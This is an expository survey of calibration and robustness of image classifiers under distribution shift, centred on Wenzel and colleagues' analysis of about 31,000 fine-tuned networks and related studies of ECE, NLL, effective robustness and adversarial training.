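In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues measured the calibration of 180 networks from 16 families. These included Vision Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither the attention of transformers nor the convolutions of older networks. Both families were among the best calibrated on ImageNet. On ImageNet-C, their ECE also rose more slowly than that of other families as the corruption became more severe, with or without temperature scaling.

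Within most network families, the larger networks had a slightly higher ECE on clean ImageNet images but a lower one on strongly corrupted images, especially after temperature scaling. The networks with the best combinations of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet were mostly also the best on three natural shifts. This is the opposite of the earlier finding about correction methods, but the two are compatible because an architecture can have a lasting advantage even if a temperature fitted to it does not.

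The amount of training data did not explain the advantage. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of BiT, a residual network, pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the ECE of the smallest model was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185, respectively. They suspected that architecture was responsible but had no experiment that isolated its effect.

Part of any rise in ECE under shift comes from the estimator. The sampling error in a bin is largest when about half the answers are correct, and shift moves many classifiers closer to 50% accuracy. Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins of equal size, each holding 400 of their 40,000 ImageNet test images. With these bins, a perfectly calibrated classifier with a confidence of 0.95 on every image would have an expected ECE of about 0.009 from sampling error alone, and one with a confidence of 0.50 would have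 0.020. ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, leaves 75 images per bin, which would raise the second classifier's expected ECE to 0.046.

This bias was strong enough to reverse a conclusion about the BiT networks. After temperature scaling, the number of bins determined whether their ECE rose or fell as classification error increased.

NLL avoids the binning problem but tracks accuracy closely. Minderer and colleagues found that NLL and classification error were highly correlated across the networks, so they fitted a straight line predicting NLL from classification error and compared the residuals. The differences between families were then largely the same as with ECE, on both ImageNet and the shifted sets. Without this adjustment, ranking networks by NLL on shifted images mostly ranks them by accuracy.

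They also asked whether a user should prefer accuracy or calibration. Of two BiT networks, one had a classification error 0.08 lower and the other had an ECE 0.009 lower. Suppose a user can refuse to accept low-confidence predictions for a fixed penalty. The more accurate network had the lower overall penalty as long as the user refused no more than about 70% of the images. A calibration gap of that size matters little compared with a large difference in accuracy.

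### How an underconfident network can improve under shift

Results from later networks again made the pattern less simple. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three networks that they call current-generation (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet-50, a Vision Transformer and a Swin Transformer). They tested the networks on ImageNet, 95 corrupted versions of it, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A.

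On ordinary ImageNet images, the newer networks were more accurate but had a higher ECE. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, and the Vision Transformer had 81.8% and 0.038. The newer networks were underconfident. On ImageNetV2, their ECE fell by between 0.022 and 0.037, while the older networks' ECE rose by between 0.016 and 0.051. As corruptions became more severe, the newer networks' accuracy and ECE both fell.

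For example, suppose a network has a confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.88 on familiar images, a gap of 0.08. On shifted images, its confidence is 0.77 and its accuracy is 0.78, a gap of only 0.01. The network is less underconfident on the shifted images because its accuracy fell by 0.10 while its confidence fell by only 0.03.

For comparison, the table also includes the same network after temperature scaling on the familiar images, and an overconfident network whose confidence and accuracy drop by the same amounts. To keep the arithmetic simple, there are two classes and every image in a row has the same confidence.

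| Network and images | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident, familiar | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.389 |
| Underconfident, shifted | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.527 |
| Same network after scaling, familiar | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.367 |
| Same network after scaling, shifted | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.544 |
| Overconfident, familiar | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.478 |
| Overconfident, shifted | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.630 |

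Under the shift, the underconfident network's NLL rises from 0.389 to 0.527 even though its ECE improves. Its calibration term falls from 0.023 to almost zero, but its refinement term grows from 0.367 to 0.527, an increase that ECE does not measure.

Temperature scaling can correct a model's underconfidence on familiar images, but that underconfidence would have offset the loss of accuracy on shifted images, so the scaled model becomes overconfident there. Hekler and colleagues saw this in EVA, where temperature scaling raised ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two highest corruption severities. Three methods more flexible than temperature scaling also raised it. For ConvNeXt, correction improved calibration on ImageNetV2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A.

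Even so, the newer networks' robustness is real. The gap between their confidence and accuracy changed less than it did for the older networks, and after correction their ECE was still lower, even under severe shift. Their high ECE on familiar images was also mostly due to the scale of their logits. Temperature scaling reduced it from 0.094 to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and from 0.038 to 0.021 for the Vision Transformer, which reverses their order. Much of the apparent conflict with the 2021 results disappears once each network has its own temperature.

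With only six networks, it is hard to tell what causes the underconfidence. All three newer ones first trained on the larger ImageNet-22k collection, and they also differ from the older ones in design and in regularisation, the techniques that limit overfitting. Hekler and colleagues did not try to separate these causes, but they retrained four of the architectures on medical images. On corrupted photographs of skin lesions, ECE and classification error rose together for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They took this as evidence that the earlier pattern came from training on huge collections of similar images and not from architecture. The illustration suggests that the pattern also requires the network to start out underconfident.

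### ECE and NLL on cloudy satellite images

The satellite imagery study *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) covers much harsher conditions, adding artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images of four datasets. It tests 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Each encoder is frozen, meaning it receives no further training, and has a linear classifier on top. Eight had trained on satellite or aerial images, seven had trained on everyday photographs, and one was an untrained baseline.

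Mean accuracy fell from 0.84 on clean images to 0.34 at the third of five cloud levels and 0.15 at the fifth. Over the same levels, mean ECE rose from 0.034 to 0.40 and then 0.56 for the satellite encoders, and from 0.038 to 0.24 and then 0.39 for the encoders trained on everyday photographs. Nearly all the encoders became overconfident.

The study offers a possible reason for the difference. The satellite encoders' internal representations changed less when the images were corrupted, so the input to the classifier on top carried little sign of the corruption and its confidence stayed high. But the two groups also differ in architecture, size and training recipe, and one satellite encoder, Panopticon, had an equally stable representation yet was the least prone of all to confident mistakes on strongly affected images.

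Calibration on clean images barely predicted calibration under cloud. Kendall's coefficient between the ECE rankings on clean images and at the third cloud level was 0.07, compared with 0.39 for the accuracy rankings. Minderer and colleagues found a much stronger relationship between clean and shifted calibration, but in networks trained or fine-tuned in full for ImageNet. Both coefficients are also very uncertain because they are based on only 16 encoders.

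*Beyond Accuracy* also reports that ECE and NLL moved in opposite directions under heavy cloud. The study gives the difference between a temperature-scaled classifier and an unscaled one at the same cloud level, so the figures describe the effect of temperature scaling under cloud, not the effect of the cloud. The averages of the published differences at the fifth cloud level are as follows.

| Encoders | Mean change in ECE from scaling | Mean change in NLL from scaling |
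|---|---|---|
| All 16 | +0.010 | −0.314 |
| Prithvi-v2-300 alone | −0.057 | −4.936 |
| The other 15 | +0.014 | −0.006 |

Prithvi accounts for nearly all of the drop in mean NLL. It had been making extremely confident mistakes, which NLL penalises without limit, so softening its probabilities lowered its NLL enormously. Its ECE changed by an amount well within the range of the other encoders. The two scores moved in the same direction for 13 of the 16 encoders, and only ViT-L/16 and ConvNeXt-L clearly combined a higher ECE with a lower NLL. The averages therefore moved in opposite directions mainly because NLL gives Prithvi's confident mistakes much more weight than ECE does.

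Swin-Tiny, an encoder trained on everyday photographs, had the highest ECE of all 16 encoders on clean images, at 0.064, but the lowest at the third cloud level, at 0.09. Temperature scaling then raised its ECE at that level by 0.069. The most likely explanation is that Swin-Tiny was underconfident on clean images, so the fitted temperature was below 1 and made it more confident on cloudy images too, where its accuracy was lower.

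Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, which also represents uncertainty about its own fit, had much the same trade-off. It roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. An ensemble of five linear classifiers helped somewhat at moderate cloud levels. For Prithvi, it lowered ECE by 0.026 at the third cloud level but raised it by 0.027 at the fifth.

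Under severe corruption, even the ranking of predictions by confidence stopped being useful. On clean images, a user could raise accuracy by rejecting the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence. This gain shrank to zero as the corruptions grew more severe, and for a few encoders, rejecting those predictions lowered accuracy.

### Forecasting accuracy from confidence

If confidence stayed calibrated under shift, a developer could estimate accuracy on new images by averaging the confidence, without labelling any of them. Several methods use a weaker version of this idea. One uses the drop in average confidence from validation images to new images to estimate how far accuracy has dropped. Another sets a confidence threshold on labelled validation images and predicts that accuracy on the new images will equal the share of them with confidence above the threshold.

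In the invented example, average confidence fell by 0.03, so the first method would forecast an accuracy of 0.85. The actual accuracy was 0.78.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods, some based on confidence and others on properties such as agreement between networks, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets, mostly of images. Most predicted performance well on synthetic corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts. Yu and colleagues note that earlier studies had mostly used synthetic corruptions, which made the methods look more dependable than they are. The same caution applies to calibration results that come only from ImageNet-C.

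### Calibration across several domains

In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021), Wald and colleagues argue for calibrating a classifier on several sources, or domains, at once so that it also works on new ones. For two classes, they require that among the images to which the classifier $f$ gives a probability $p$, a share $p$ belongs to the positive class in every training domain $e$:

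$$\mathbb{P}(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = p,\ E = e) = p \quad \text{for all } p \text{ and } e$$

They treat this as a simple form of invariance, the idea that a classifier should rely only on relations that hold in every domain. The approach is attractive partly because standard scores already measure calibration and many existing methods improve it. Unlike most work on adapting to new domains, it also doesn't assume that unlabelled images from the target domain are available.

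In a hypothetical task, a classifier must tell cows from camels, which are equally common. In one domain 90% of the animals stand on their usual background, grass for cows and sand for camels, and in a second domain 80% do. A classifier that uses only the background is therefore right 90% of the time in the first domain and 80% in the second. If it always reports a confidence of 0.85, it is calibrated on an equal mix of the two domains but off by 0.05 in each. A second classifier uses only the animal's shape and is right 75% of the time in both domains. If it always reports a confidence of 0.75, it is calibrated in each.

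Suppose that in a third domain only 10% of the animals stand on their usual background. The first classifier's accuracy falls to 10%, while the second's stays at 75%. Requiring calibration in each training domain would have selected the second classifier, although it was less accurate in both.

The argument depends on several conditions:

- The misleading relation has to differ between the training domains. If 90% of the animals stood on their usual background in both, the background classifier would pass with a confidence of 0.90.
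- There have to be enough domains for the number of misleading features. Suppose lighting also predicts the class, with an accuracy of 80% in the first domain and 90% in the second. A classifier that uses background on half the images and lighting on the other half is right 85% of the time in both domains, so it passes with a confidence of 0.85.
- The classifier must not be able to recognise the domain. If each domain's camera leaves a mark on its photographs, the background classifier can report 0.90 for one and 0.80 for the other and pass.
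- The stable relation has to hold in the new domain too. If the new animals are calves and young camels with similar shapes, calibration in the old domains gives no protection.

A requirement for calibration across domains must be combined with one for accuracy, because uninformative classifiers can also be calibrated across domains. Most papers report expected calibration error (ECE) on a single in-distribution test set, which does not test calibration across domains. This limitation matters for the later test of these claims by Wenzel and colleagues.

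### Accuracy on the line

To judge whether adversarial training helps under shift, we need to know how accurate a network would have been on the shifted images without it. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) plotted each network's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy and found that on many datasets the points lay close to a straight line, so ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy well there. This held across architectures, training set sizes and lengths of training, on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as well as on satellite images and wildlife photographs. The relation was weaker on some synthetic corruptions and on a set of tissue images, and on some datasets ID and OOD accuracy move in opposite directions.

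The line is straight only on a scale that stretches differences in accuracy near 0% and 100%, such as the logit, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Equal steps in percentage points are not equally difficult, since going from 90% to 95% removes half of the errors, while going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth.

Effective robustness, the measure that Taori and colleagues introduced in 2020, is the vertical distance from this line:

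$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}})$$

Here $\beta$ gives the OOD accuracy expected from a given ID accuracy, and researchers fit it to ordinary networks with no special robustness training.

Suppose that for ordinary networks a certain shift multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.55. A network with 80% ID accuracy has odds of 4 to 1. The shift reduces them to 2.2 to 1, so its expected OOD accuracy is 69%. An adversarially trained version of the same network has an ID accuracy of 71.5%. Its odds fall from 2.51 to 1.38, so its expected OOD accuracy is 58%. If its actual OOD accuracy is 60%, its effective robustness is 2 percentage points.

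Adversarial training has made the network more robust than expected from its in-distribution accuracy, but 9 points less accurate on the shifted images than the ordinarily trained version. Researchers could report these figures as a success or a failure, depending on which comparison they use.

The adjustment is less reliable for adversarially trained networks because they often have lower clean accuracy than current ordinary networks. The part of the line that applies to them therefore comes from older or smaller networks, or ones trained on less data. If those networks lie above or below the line that better ones follow, the residual is off by the same amount, so a residual of 2 points could easily come from the choice of baseline.

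### Adversarially trained networks on shifted images

Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic changes, including adversarial attacks, led to little or no robustness to natural ones. After controlling for clean accuracy, they found that adversarially trained networks mostly had no useful advantage on new photographs.

Croce and colleagues reported a more favourable result for the CIFAR-10 networks in RobustBench. Those with higher robust accuracy also tended to be more accurate on several shifted versions of the dataset. On the corrupted version, the robust networks were clearly more accurate than ordinarily trained ones, especially if they had been trained against Euclidean attacks.

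In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 55 ImageNet models under many attacks and on several shifted datasets. They found that, for a given architecture, the version that resisted attacks better did worse under natural shift. Pre-training on more data, or without labels, improved robustness to natural shift.

Much of this disagreement comes from clean accuracy. Among robust networks, those that resist attacks best often also have the highest clean accuracy, partly because they trained on more data. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, and the well-known one from 2018 has 87.14%. If a shift multiplied each network's odds of a correct prediction by 0.55, their accuracies would fall to 89% and 79%. This 10-point difference would appear even if resistance to attack had no effect.

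Bunzel found that robust networks lose an average of 8.5 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet compared with ordinary networks of the same architecture. In the worked example, that loss lowers expected OOD accuracy by 11 points. The trade-off that Liu and colleagues report could therefore arise even if adversarial training does no specific harm under shift. The lower accuracy still matters to someone choosing between the two networks, whatever its cause.

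The type of shift explains much of the remaining variation. Adversarial training makes a network's output less sensitive to small pixel changes. Random noise consists of many small, independent changes, so an adversarially trained network should tolerate more of it. This is not guaranteed, because the noise can exceed the changes used in training. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 typically moves a colour value by about 20/255, five times the usual ImageNet training budget of 4/255.

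Other shifts have less in common with attacks. Fog changes brightness and contrast over large areas, and a sketch removes colour and texture. Learning to ignore small pixel changes does not necessarily help a network cope with either. An average over all the corruptions in ImageNet-C can hide this, because gains on noise may offset losses elsewhere. The average then depends on how many noise-like corruptions the benchmark includes.

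These studies test whether resistance to attack improves ordinary accuracy on shifted images. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the resistance itself survives a shift. They attacked 706 robust networks on images from 23 shifted datasets and tried six kinds of attack that the networks had not been trained to resist. Robust accuracy dropped severely under shift. Some of the drop is unavoidable, because accuracy falls under shift even without an attack.

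The networks with the highest robust accuracy on ID images also tended to have the highest robust accuracy on shifted ones, and the relation was nearly linear. Li and colleagues used this relation to estimate how further progress on the standard benchmark would affect robust accuracy on shifted images, and predicted that existing training methods were unlikely to make it high. A low adversarial error on ID images therefore helps predict which network will resist attacks best after a shift, but it greatly understates how often that network will fail.

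## Three scores measured on 31,000 fine-tuned networks

The studies of distribution shift described so far each measured one or two of the scores, on different networks and different images. In 2022 Wenzel and colleagues measured ECE, NLL and adversarial error on the same networks, using both familiar and shifted images, to find which score best predicts accuracy after a shift. They say nobody had previously compared these scores under the same conditions on real data.

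The nine network designs date from 2021 or earlier and do not include ConvNeXt, BEiT or EVA, whose calibration behaved differently under distribution shift.

### Thirty-six datasets and a grid of settings

The study follows a common way of building a classifier. A developer downloads a network already trained on ImageNet and trains it further (fine-tunes it) on a smaller set of images for a specific task. After deployment, the classes stay the same but the images may change, so the study examines the shift from the fine-tuning images to later ones. ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2 instead test a shift away from ImageNet itself.

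Three of the nine designs are convolutional (ResNet50d, DenseNet169 and EfficientNetV2), three are transformers (ViT-B, DeiT and Swin), and three use neither convolutions nor standard attention (MLP-Mixer, ResMLP and gMLP).

The datasets form ten tasks, and all datasets in a task share the same classes. Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned each network on one dataset, then tested it on unused images from that dataset (ID) and on the other datasets in the task (OOD). A task with four datasets therefore gives 4 × 3 = 12 ID-OOD pairs. Four tasks come from WILDS, a collection of benchmarks with fixed ID and OOD test sets, and give one pair each.

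The table lists the tasks, with the classification error of DeiT, which had the lowest average error of the nine.

| Task | Images | Fine-tuning datasets | Pairs | DeiT, ID error | DeiT, OOD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photographs, art paintings, cartoons, sketches | 4 | 12 | 3.3% | 33.3% |
| VLCS | Photographs from four collections | 4 | 12 | 11.8% | 32.8% |
| DomainNet | Photographs, paintings and four kinds of drawing or graphic | 6 | 30 | 31.6% | 70.3% |
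| OfficeHome | Art, clip art, product pictures, photographs | 4 | 12 | 13.1% | 34.1% |
| SVIRO | Simulated interiors of ten car models | 10 | 90 | 1.4% | 21.9% |
| Terra Incognita | Wildlife cameras at four locations | 4 | 12 | 12.7% | 66.1% |
| Camelyon17 (WILDS) | Tissue slides | 1 | 1 | 2.2% | 15.6% |
| FMoW (WILDS) | Satellite images | 1 | 1 | 46.8% | 54.3% |
| iWildCam (WILDS) | Wildlife cameras | 1 | 1 | 27.5% | 28.9% |
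| RxRx1 (WILDS) | Microscope images of cells | 1 | 1 | 92.5% | 93.9% |

This makes 36 fine-tuning datasets and 172 pairs, 90 of them from SVIRO. The shifts differ widely in difficulty. DeiT's error rises by 53 percentage points on images from a new camera location in Terra Incognita, but by only 1.4 points on iWildCam, which also consists of wildlife photographs.

For every design and dataset, Wenzel and colleagues varied five settings:

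- The learning rate was 0.0005 or 0.00005.
- Training lasted 10 or 100 passes through the data.
- Fine-tuning changed the whole network or only its final layer, the head.
- The training images received no extra augmentation, or one of two schemes that randomly alter them, RandAugment and AugMix.
- The training set contained all the available images, 100 per class or 10 per class.

These choices give 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 72 combinations, and so 72 × 9 × 36 = 23,328 networks. The total in the paper is more than 31,000. A preliminary search over 16 combinations of learning rate and training length on three datasets probably accounts for the difference. If that search also covered all the other settings, it added 7,776 networks, for a total of 31,104.

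The whole experiment took about 17 GPU-years. To limit the computing time, Wenzel and colleagues ran each configuration with only one random seed.

### Six metrics on ID, corrupted and OOD images

Three of the six metrics are classification error, NLL and ECE with ten bins. The description of the metrics does not include temperature scaling, so differences in NLL and ECE between networks may partly reflect the scale of their logits.

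Wenzel and colleagues measured adversarial error with the APGD attack at two Euclidean budgets, 0.001 and 0.02, so it counts as two metrics. Both budgets are far below the 0.5 usual for CIFAR-10. Unless they state otherwise, they report the average error over the two budgets.

The sixth metric, demographic disparity, is a proxy for invariance. An algorithm splits the test images into two groups, chosen to make the classifier's predictions appear as dependent on the group as possible, and the metric measures how much the predictions differ between the groups. Researchers normally use it to study fairness, but here the groups need not correspond to anything meaningful.

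Wenzel and colleagues computed the metrics on the ID test images, corrupted copies of them and the OOD images. The corrupted copies used 17 types of corruption from Hendrycks and Dietterich, each at five severities. Wenzel and colleagues did not measure adversarial error on these copies, so each network has 16 scores: six on ID images, four on corrupted images and six on OOD images.

Six of the tasks also have held-out OOD data, as in the earlier PACS example. The four WILDS tasks have only one OOD set each, so nothing remains to hold out.

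The evaluation code is available as a software library, *Assaying Out-of-Distribution Inspector*, which lets others run the same metrics on their own networks.

### A factor analysis of the scores

Wenzel and colleagues first ran a factor analysis to see which scores vary together. This method estimates a few hidden quantities, called factors, that can reproduce most of the differences in a large table. Each row of their table was a network, and each column was one of the scores.

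The analysis included only the networks fine-tuned on full datasets, which in theory gives 9 × 36 × 24 = 7,776 rows. The OOD columns contain each network's average over all the OOD datasets in its task.

A few NLL values were a problem. Most lay between 0 and 5, but some reached 10 billion. Factor analysis begins by subtracting each column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A single value of 10 billion among 7,776 rows would make the standard deviation about 113 million, and the difference between an NLL of 1 and one of 5 would all but vanish. Wenzel and colleagues therefore replaced every NLL value $x$ with

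$$f(x) = 10\,\bigl(1 - e^{-x/10}\bigr)$$

This turns 1 into 0.95 and 5 into 3.9, and maps values above about 50 to nearly 10. The order of the networks stays the same, and the extreme values no longer dominate.

After standardisation, the analysis approximates each column $c_i$ as a weighted sum of the factors:

$$c_i \approx \lambda_{i1} f_1 + \lambda_{i2} f_2 + \dots + \lambda_{ik} f_k$$

The weights $\lambda$ are called loadings and lie between −1 and 1. If the factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between two columns is roughly the sum of the products of their loadings. For example, if classification error has a loading of 0.9 on the first factor, NLL has 0.8, and both have zero loadings on the other factors, their correlation is about 0.72. If ECE has a loading of 0.1 on the first factor and 0.9 on the third, its correlation with classification error is only about 0.09.

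Researchers have to choose how many factors to keep. Wenzel and colleagues kept those with an eigenvalue of at least 1, which left four. The eigenvalue measures how much of the variation a factor explains, and each standardised column has a variance of 1, so a factor below this threshold explains less variation than a single column contains. The factors can also be rotated without changing the fit, so researchers choose a rotation that makes the loadings easy to read. Wenzel and colleagues used the equamax rotation and found that other standard rotations made little difference.

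The four factors were easy to interpret:

| Factor | Scores with high loadings |
|---|---|
| 1 | Classification error, NLL and adversarial error on ID images, and classification error and NLL on corrupted images |
| 2 | Nearly all the OOD scores, and no others |
| 3 | ECE |
| 4 | Demographic disparity |

Classification error and NLL on OOD images also loaded highly on the first factor, which suggested to Wenzel and colleagues that ID error can predict OOD error fairly well. The second factor, an OOD factor, suggested that it cannot predict OOD error completely. Adversarial error on ID images and the scores on corrupted images barely loaded on this second factor, a first sign that neither reproduces the effects of a natural shift.

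Classification error and NLL share a factor, which is consistent with the high correlations that Ashukha and colleagues and Minderer and colleagues found between NLL and accuracy. But the table mixes networks fine-tuned on very different datasets, and that alone could produce much of this pattern. DeiT's ID error, for example, is 1.4% on SVIRO and 92.5% on RxRx1. A hard dataset raises classification error, NLL and adversarial error for every network, so the three would rise and fall together across the table even if they ranked the networks differently on each dataset. The factor analysis therefore doesn't show whether one score can replace another when a developer chooses between networks for a single task.

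### Averaging rank correlations over tasks

For their main results, Wenzel and colleagues avoided mixing datasets because doing so can create a misleading trend. They give the example of two ID/OOD dataset pairs, an easy one with low errors on both ID and OOD images and a hard one with high errors on both. When networks from both pairs are plotted together, OOD error rises with ID error, even if the two are unrelated within each pair.

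They therefore computed Spearman's rank correlation separately for each of the 172 pairs, over all the designs, augmentation schemes and fine-tuning methods. They then combined the coefficients into one score for how well metric $A$ on ID images predicts metric $B$ on OOD images:

$$\text{score}(A,B) = \sum_i w_i\,\rho\bigl(A_{\text{ID}_i},\,B_{\text{OOD}_i}\bigr), \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{|T_i|}$$

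Here $|T_i|$ is the number of pairs in the task containing pair $i$. Each SVIRO pair has weight 1/90 and the single FMoW pair has weight 1, so every task counts equally.

The weights within each task add up to 1, so over ten tasks they add up to 10, and the formula as printed could give scores as high as 10. All the published scores lie between −1 and 1, as correlations do, which implies that the sum was also divided by the number of tasks.

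To see how much the weighting matters, suppose a metric has a correlation of 0.2 with OOD error on every SVIRO pair and 0.6 on every other pair. A plain average over the 172 pairs is 0.39, because SVIRO makes up more than half of the pairs. The task-weighted sum is 0.2 + 9 × 0.6 = 5.6, and dividing by 10 gives 0.56.

Wenzel and colleagues point out that the averaged score is not itself a correlation. An average of 1 would mean that ID and OOD scores put the networks in the same order on every pair, but the slope and height of the relation could still differ from pair to pair. An average near 0 may mean that the two scores are unrelated everywhere, or that they are strongly related in opposite directions on different tasks.

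Wenzel and colleagues also tried linear correlations, which gave the same order of predictiveness among the metrics. They preferred rank correlations because some of the relationships were curved.

### Removing what ID error already predicts

A score can correlate with OOD error only because it tracks ID error. To account for this, Wenzel and colleagues fitted a straight line for each pair that predicts OOD error from ID error. The residual is a network's actual OOD error minus its predicted OOD error, much as in effective robustness. They then computed the rank correlation between each score and the residuals, and averaged over tasks as before.

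The following five invented networks show the effect. All figures are errors in per cent, except the residuals, which are in percentage points.

| Network | ID error | OOD error | Predicted OOD error | Residual | Error on corrupted images | Error on held-out OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 31 | 30 | +1 | 20 | 41 |
| B | 12 | 32 | 34 | −2 | 23 | 38 |
| C | 14 | 38 | 38 | 0 | 25 | 45 |
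| D | 16 | 44 | 42 | +2 | 30 | 52 |
| E | 18 | 45 | 46 | −1 | 33 | 47 |

Error on corrupted images ranks the networks in exactly the same order as OOD error, so their correlation is 1. Held-out error swaps A with B and D with E, so its correlation with OOD error is only 0.8. After the adjustment, held-out error has the higher correlation. Corrupted error has a correlation of 0 with the residuals because it only reproduces the ranking by ID error. Held-out error has a correlation of 0.6 with the residuals because it is relatively low for B, which did better than predicted, and high for D, which did worse.

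The paper's own example is classification error on corrupted images. Its averaged correlation with OOD error was 0.44, close to the 0.49 for ordinary ID error, but its score fell to 0.01 after the adjustment. Corrupted error and ID error had an averaged correlation of 0.68, so they ranked the networks in a similar order. A developer who saw only the unadjusted figure might think that testing on corrupted images was worth the extra computing.

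The adjusted figure cannot be derived from the other three. If 0.44, 0.49 and 0.68 were linear correlations from one dataset, the correlation with the residuals would be 0.12. But the formula that gives 0.12 need not hold for averages over many pairs, or for rank correlations with the residuals of a straight line. The adjusted score has to be computed on each pair before averaging, as Wenzel and colleagues did.

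### Which scores predict OOD error

Of all the ID scores, classification error best predicted OOD error, with an averaged correlation of 0.49. The averaged correlations for ECE, NLL and adversarial error on ID images were therefore no higher than 0.49.

ID error was also the strongest ID predictor in each individual task. Wenzel and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty, measured as the share of ID accuracy that the networks lost under shift, and found no clear pattern in how the correlations varied with difficulty.

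The study describes NLL and adversarial error as weak predictors compared with accuracy. After the adjustment, both added little or nothing. One likely reason NLL is weak, even though it shares a factor with classification error, is that the factor analysis compared networks across datasets, while the correlations compare them within a pair. Within a pair, differences in calibration make up a larger part of the differences in NLL, and calibration on ID images was a poor predictor of OOD error. NLL after temperature scaling might have predicted OOD error better, but the study did not include it.

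ID error accounted for all of the correlation between adversarial error and OOD error, so Wenzel and colleagues concluded that attacks are a poor model of natural shifts. This agrees with Taori and colleagues' 2020 findings. Adversarial error did correlate strongly with classification error on corrupted images, so it is somewhat informative for a developer who expects noise or blur. However, none of the training settings in the grid included attacked images, so the results cover only differences in fragility between ordinarily trained networks and don't test whether adversarial training helps under shift.

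Calibration on ID images predicted neither classification error nor NLL on OOD images. On ID images alone, networks with lower ECE also tended to have lower classification error, as Minderer and colleagues had found a year earlier.

Performance on ImageNet before fine-tuning was more useful, ranking among the strongest predictors of OOD error after adjustment for ID error. But every network of the same design starts from the same pre-trained version, so ImageNet performance takes at most nine values on each pair. Anything else that distinguishes the nine designs, such as the amount of pre-training data, could produce the same correlation. Performance on five variants of ImageNet, including ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch, was almost perfectly correlated with performance on ImageNet and added little.

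### The value of held-out OOD data

Classification error on held-out OOD data predicted OOD error better than ID error did, and still added substantial information after the adjustment. Wenzel and colleagues call it the most reliable way to choose a model in their study.

The comparison is not quite even, because the held-out scores can cover only six of the tasks and the ID scores can cover all ten. Held-out data may also resemble the target closely. In SVIRO, a developer who wants to predict performance in one simulated car has test images from eight others, all made by the same simulator. The nearest equivalent in PACS is to use art paintings and cartoons to predict performance on sketches. A developer who does not know what later images will look like cannot be sure that the held-out data resemble them.

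The held-out data also allowed a test of the general claim by Wald and colleagues that calibration on several domains protects a classifier under shift. The correlation between held-out ECE and OOD error varied in sign across tasks. It was positive on OfficeHome, where better-calibrated networks were more accurate, and negative on DomainNet. Wenzel and colleagues read this as contradicting the claim. The test is only partial, because Wald and colleagues required calibration in each of several training domains, while these networks were trained on one domain and the held-out score averages ECE over others.

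### Which scores carry over to OOD images

A separate analysis measured how well each metric on ID images predicts the same metric on OOD images. The relationship was strongest for adversarial error and weakest for ECE, with classification error in between at 0.49.

Adversarial error carried over to shifted images better than classification error did, so it cannot have been just a copy of classification error, even though the attack budgets were small. It seems to have measured a sensitivity to small pixel changes that persists when the images change. *OODRobustBench* later found, similarly, that the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks on ID images predicted their robust accuracy on shifted ones. A network's resistance to attack can thus be one of its more stable properties without giving a developer any new information about its accuracy on a different kind of photograph.

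Many deployed systems have had their confidence corrected only on ID images. Because ECE transfers weakly, Wenzel and colleagues warn that this correction does not make the systems well calibrated after a shift. Ovadia and colleagues raised the same concern about distorted images in 2019. The 2022 result extends it to natural shifts and to the ranking of networks, since the best-calibrated network on familiar images may not be the best calibrated on new ones.

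For most metrics, corrupted images predicted OOD scores no better than clean ID images did, but ECE on corrupted images predicted OOD ECE considerably better than ECE on clean images did. This is probably because corruption lowers accuracy and so shows whether a network's confidence falls with it. Demographic disparity also predicted OOD calibration well, but it did not predict OOD error. Held-out OOD data gave the best prediction for every metric.

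### Four shapes of the relation between ID and OOD accuracy

Averaged correlations hide large differences between pairs. Wenzel and colleagues plotted OOD accuracy against ID accuracy for all 172 pairs, with one point per network, and described four typical shapes.

| Shape | Example (fine-tuning data → OOD data) | What the networks do |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | DomainNet clip art → sketches | More accurate on ID images, more accurate on OOD images |
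| Vertical line | PACS sketches → photographs | Nearly equal ID accuracy, very different OOD accuracy |
| Horizontal line | DomainNet infographics → quick drawings | Different ID accuracy, very low OOD accuracy throughout |
| Cloud | Terra Incognita location 46 → location 38 | No visible relation |

*Accuracy on the Line* reported the rising pattern in 2021. When the line is vertical, most ID accuracies are close to 1, so a developer can hardly use them to choose between networks. Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that many networks fit the ID data equally well and the data do not determine which of them will work elsewhere. When the line is horizontal, what the networks learned from the ID images is useless on the OOD images.

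The shape depended mostly on the task. Nearly all pairs in DomainNet, OfficeHome, FMoW, iWildCam and RxRx1 had a rising line. Pairs in SVIRO and Camelyon17 almost always had a vertical line. PACS and VLCS had some pairs of each kind. Pairs in Terra Incognita had either a horizontal line or a cloud.

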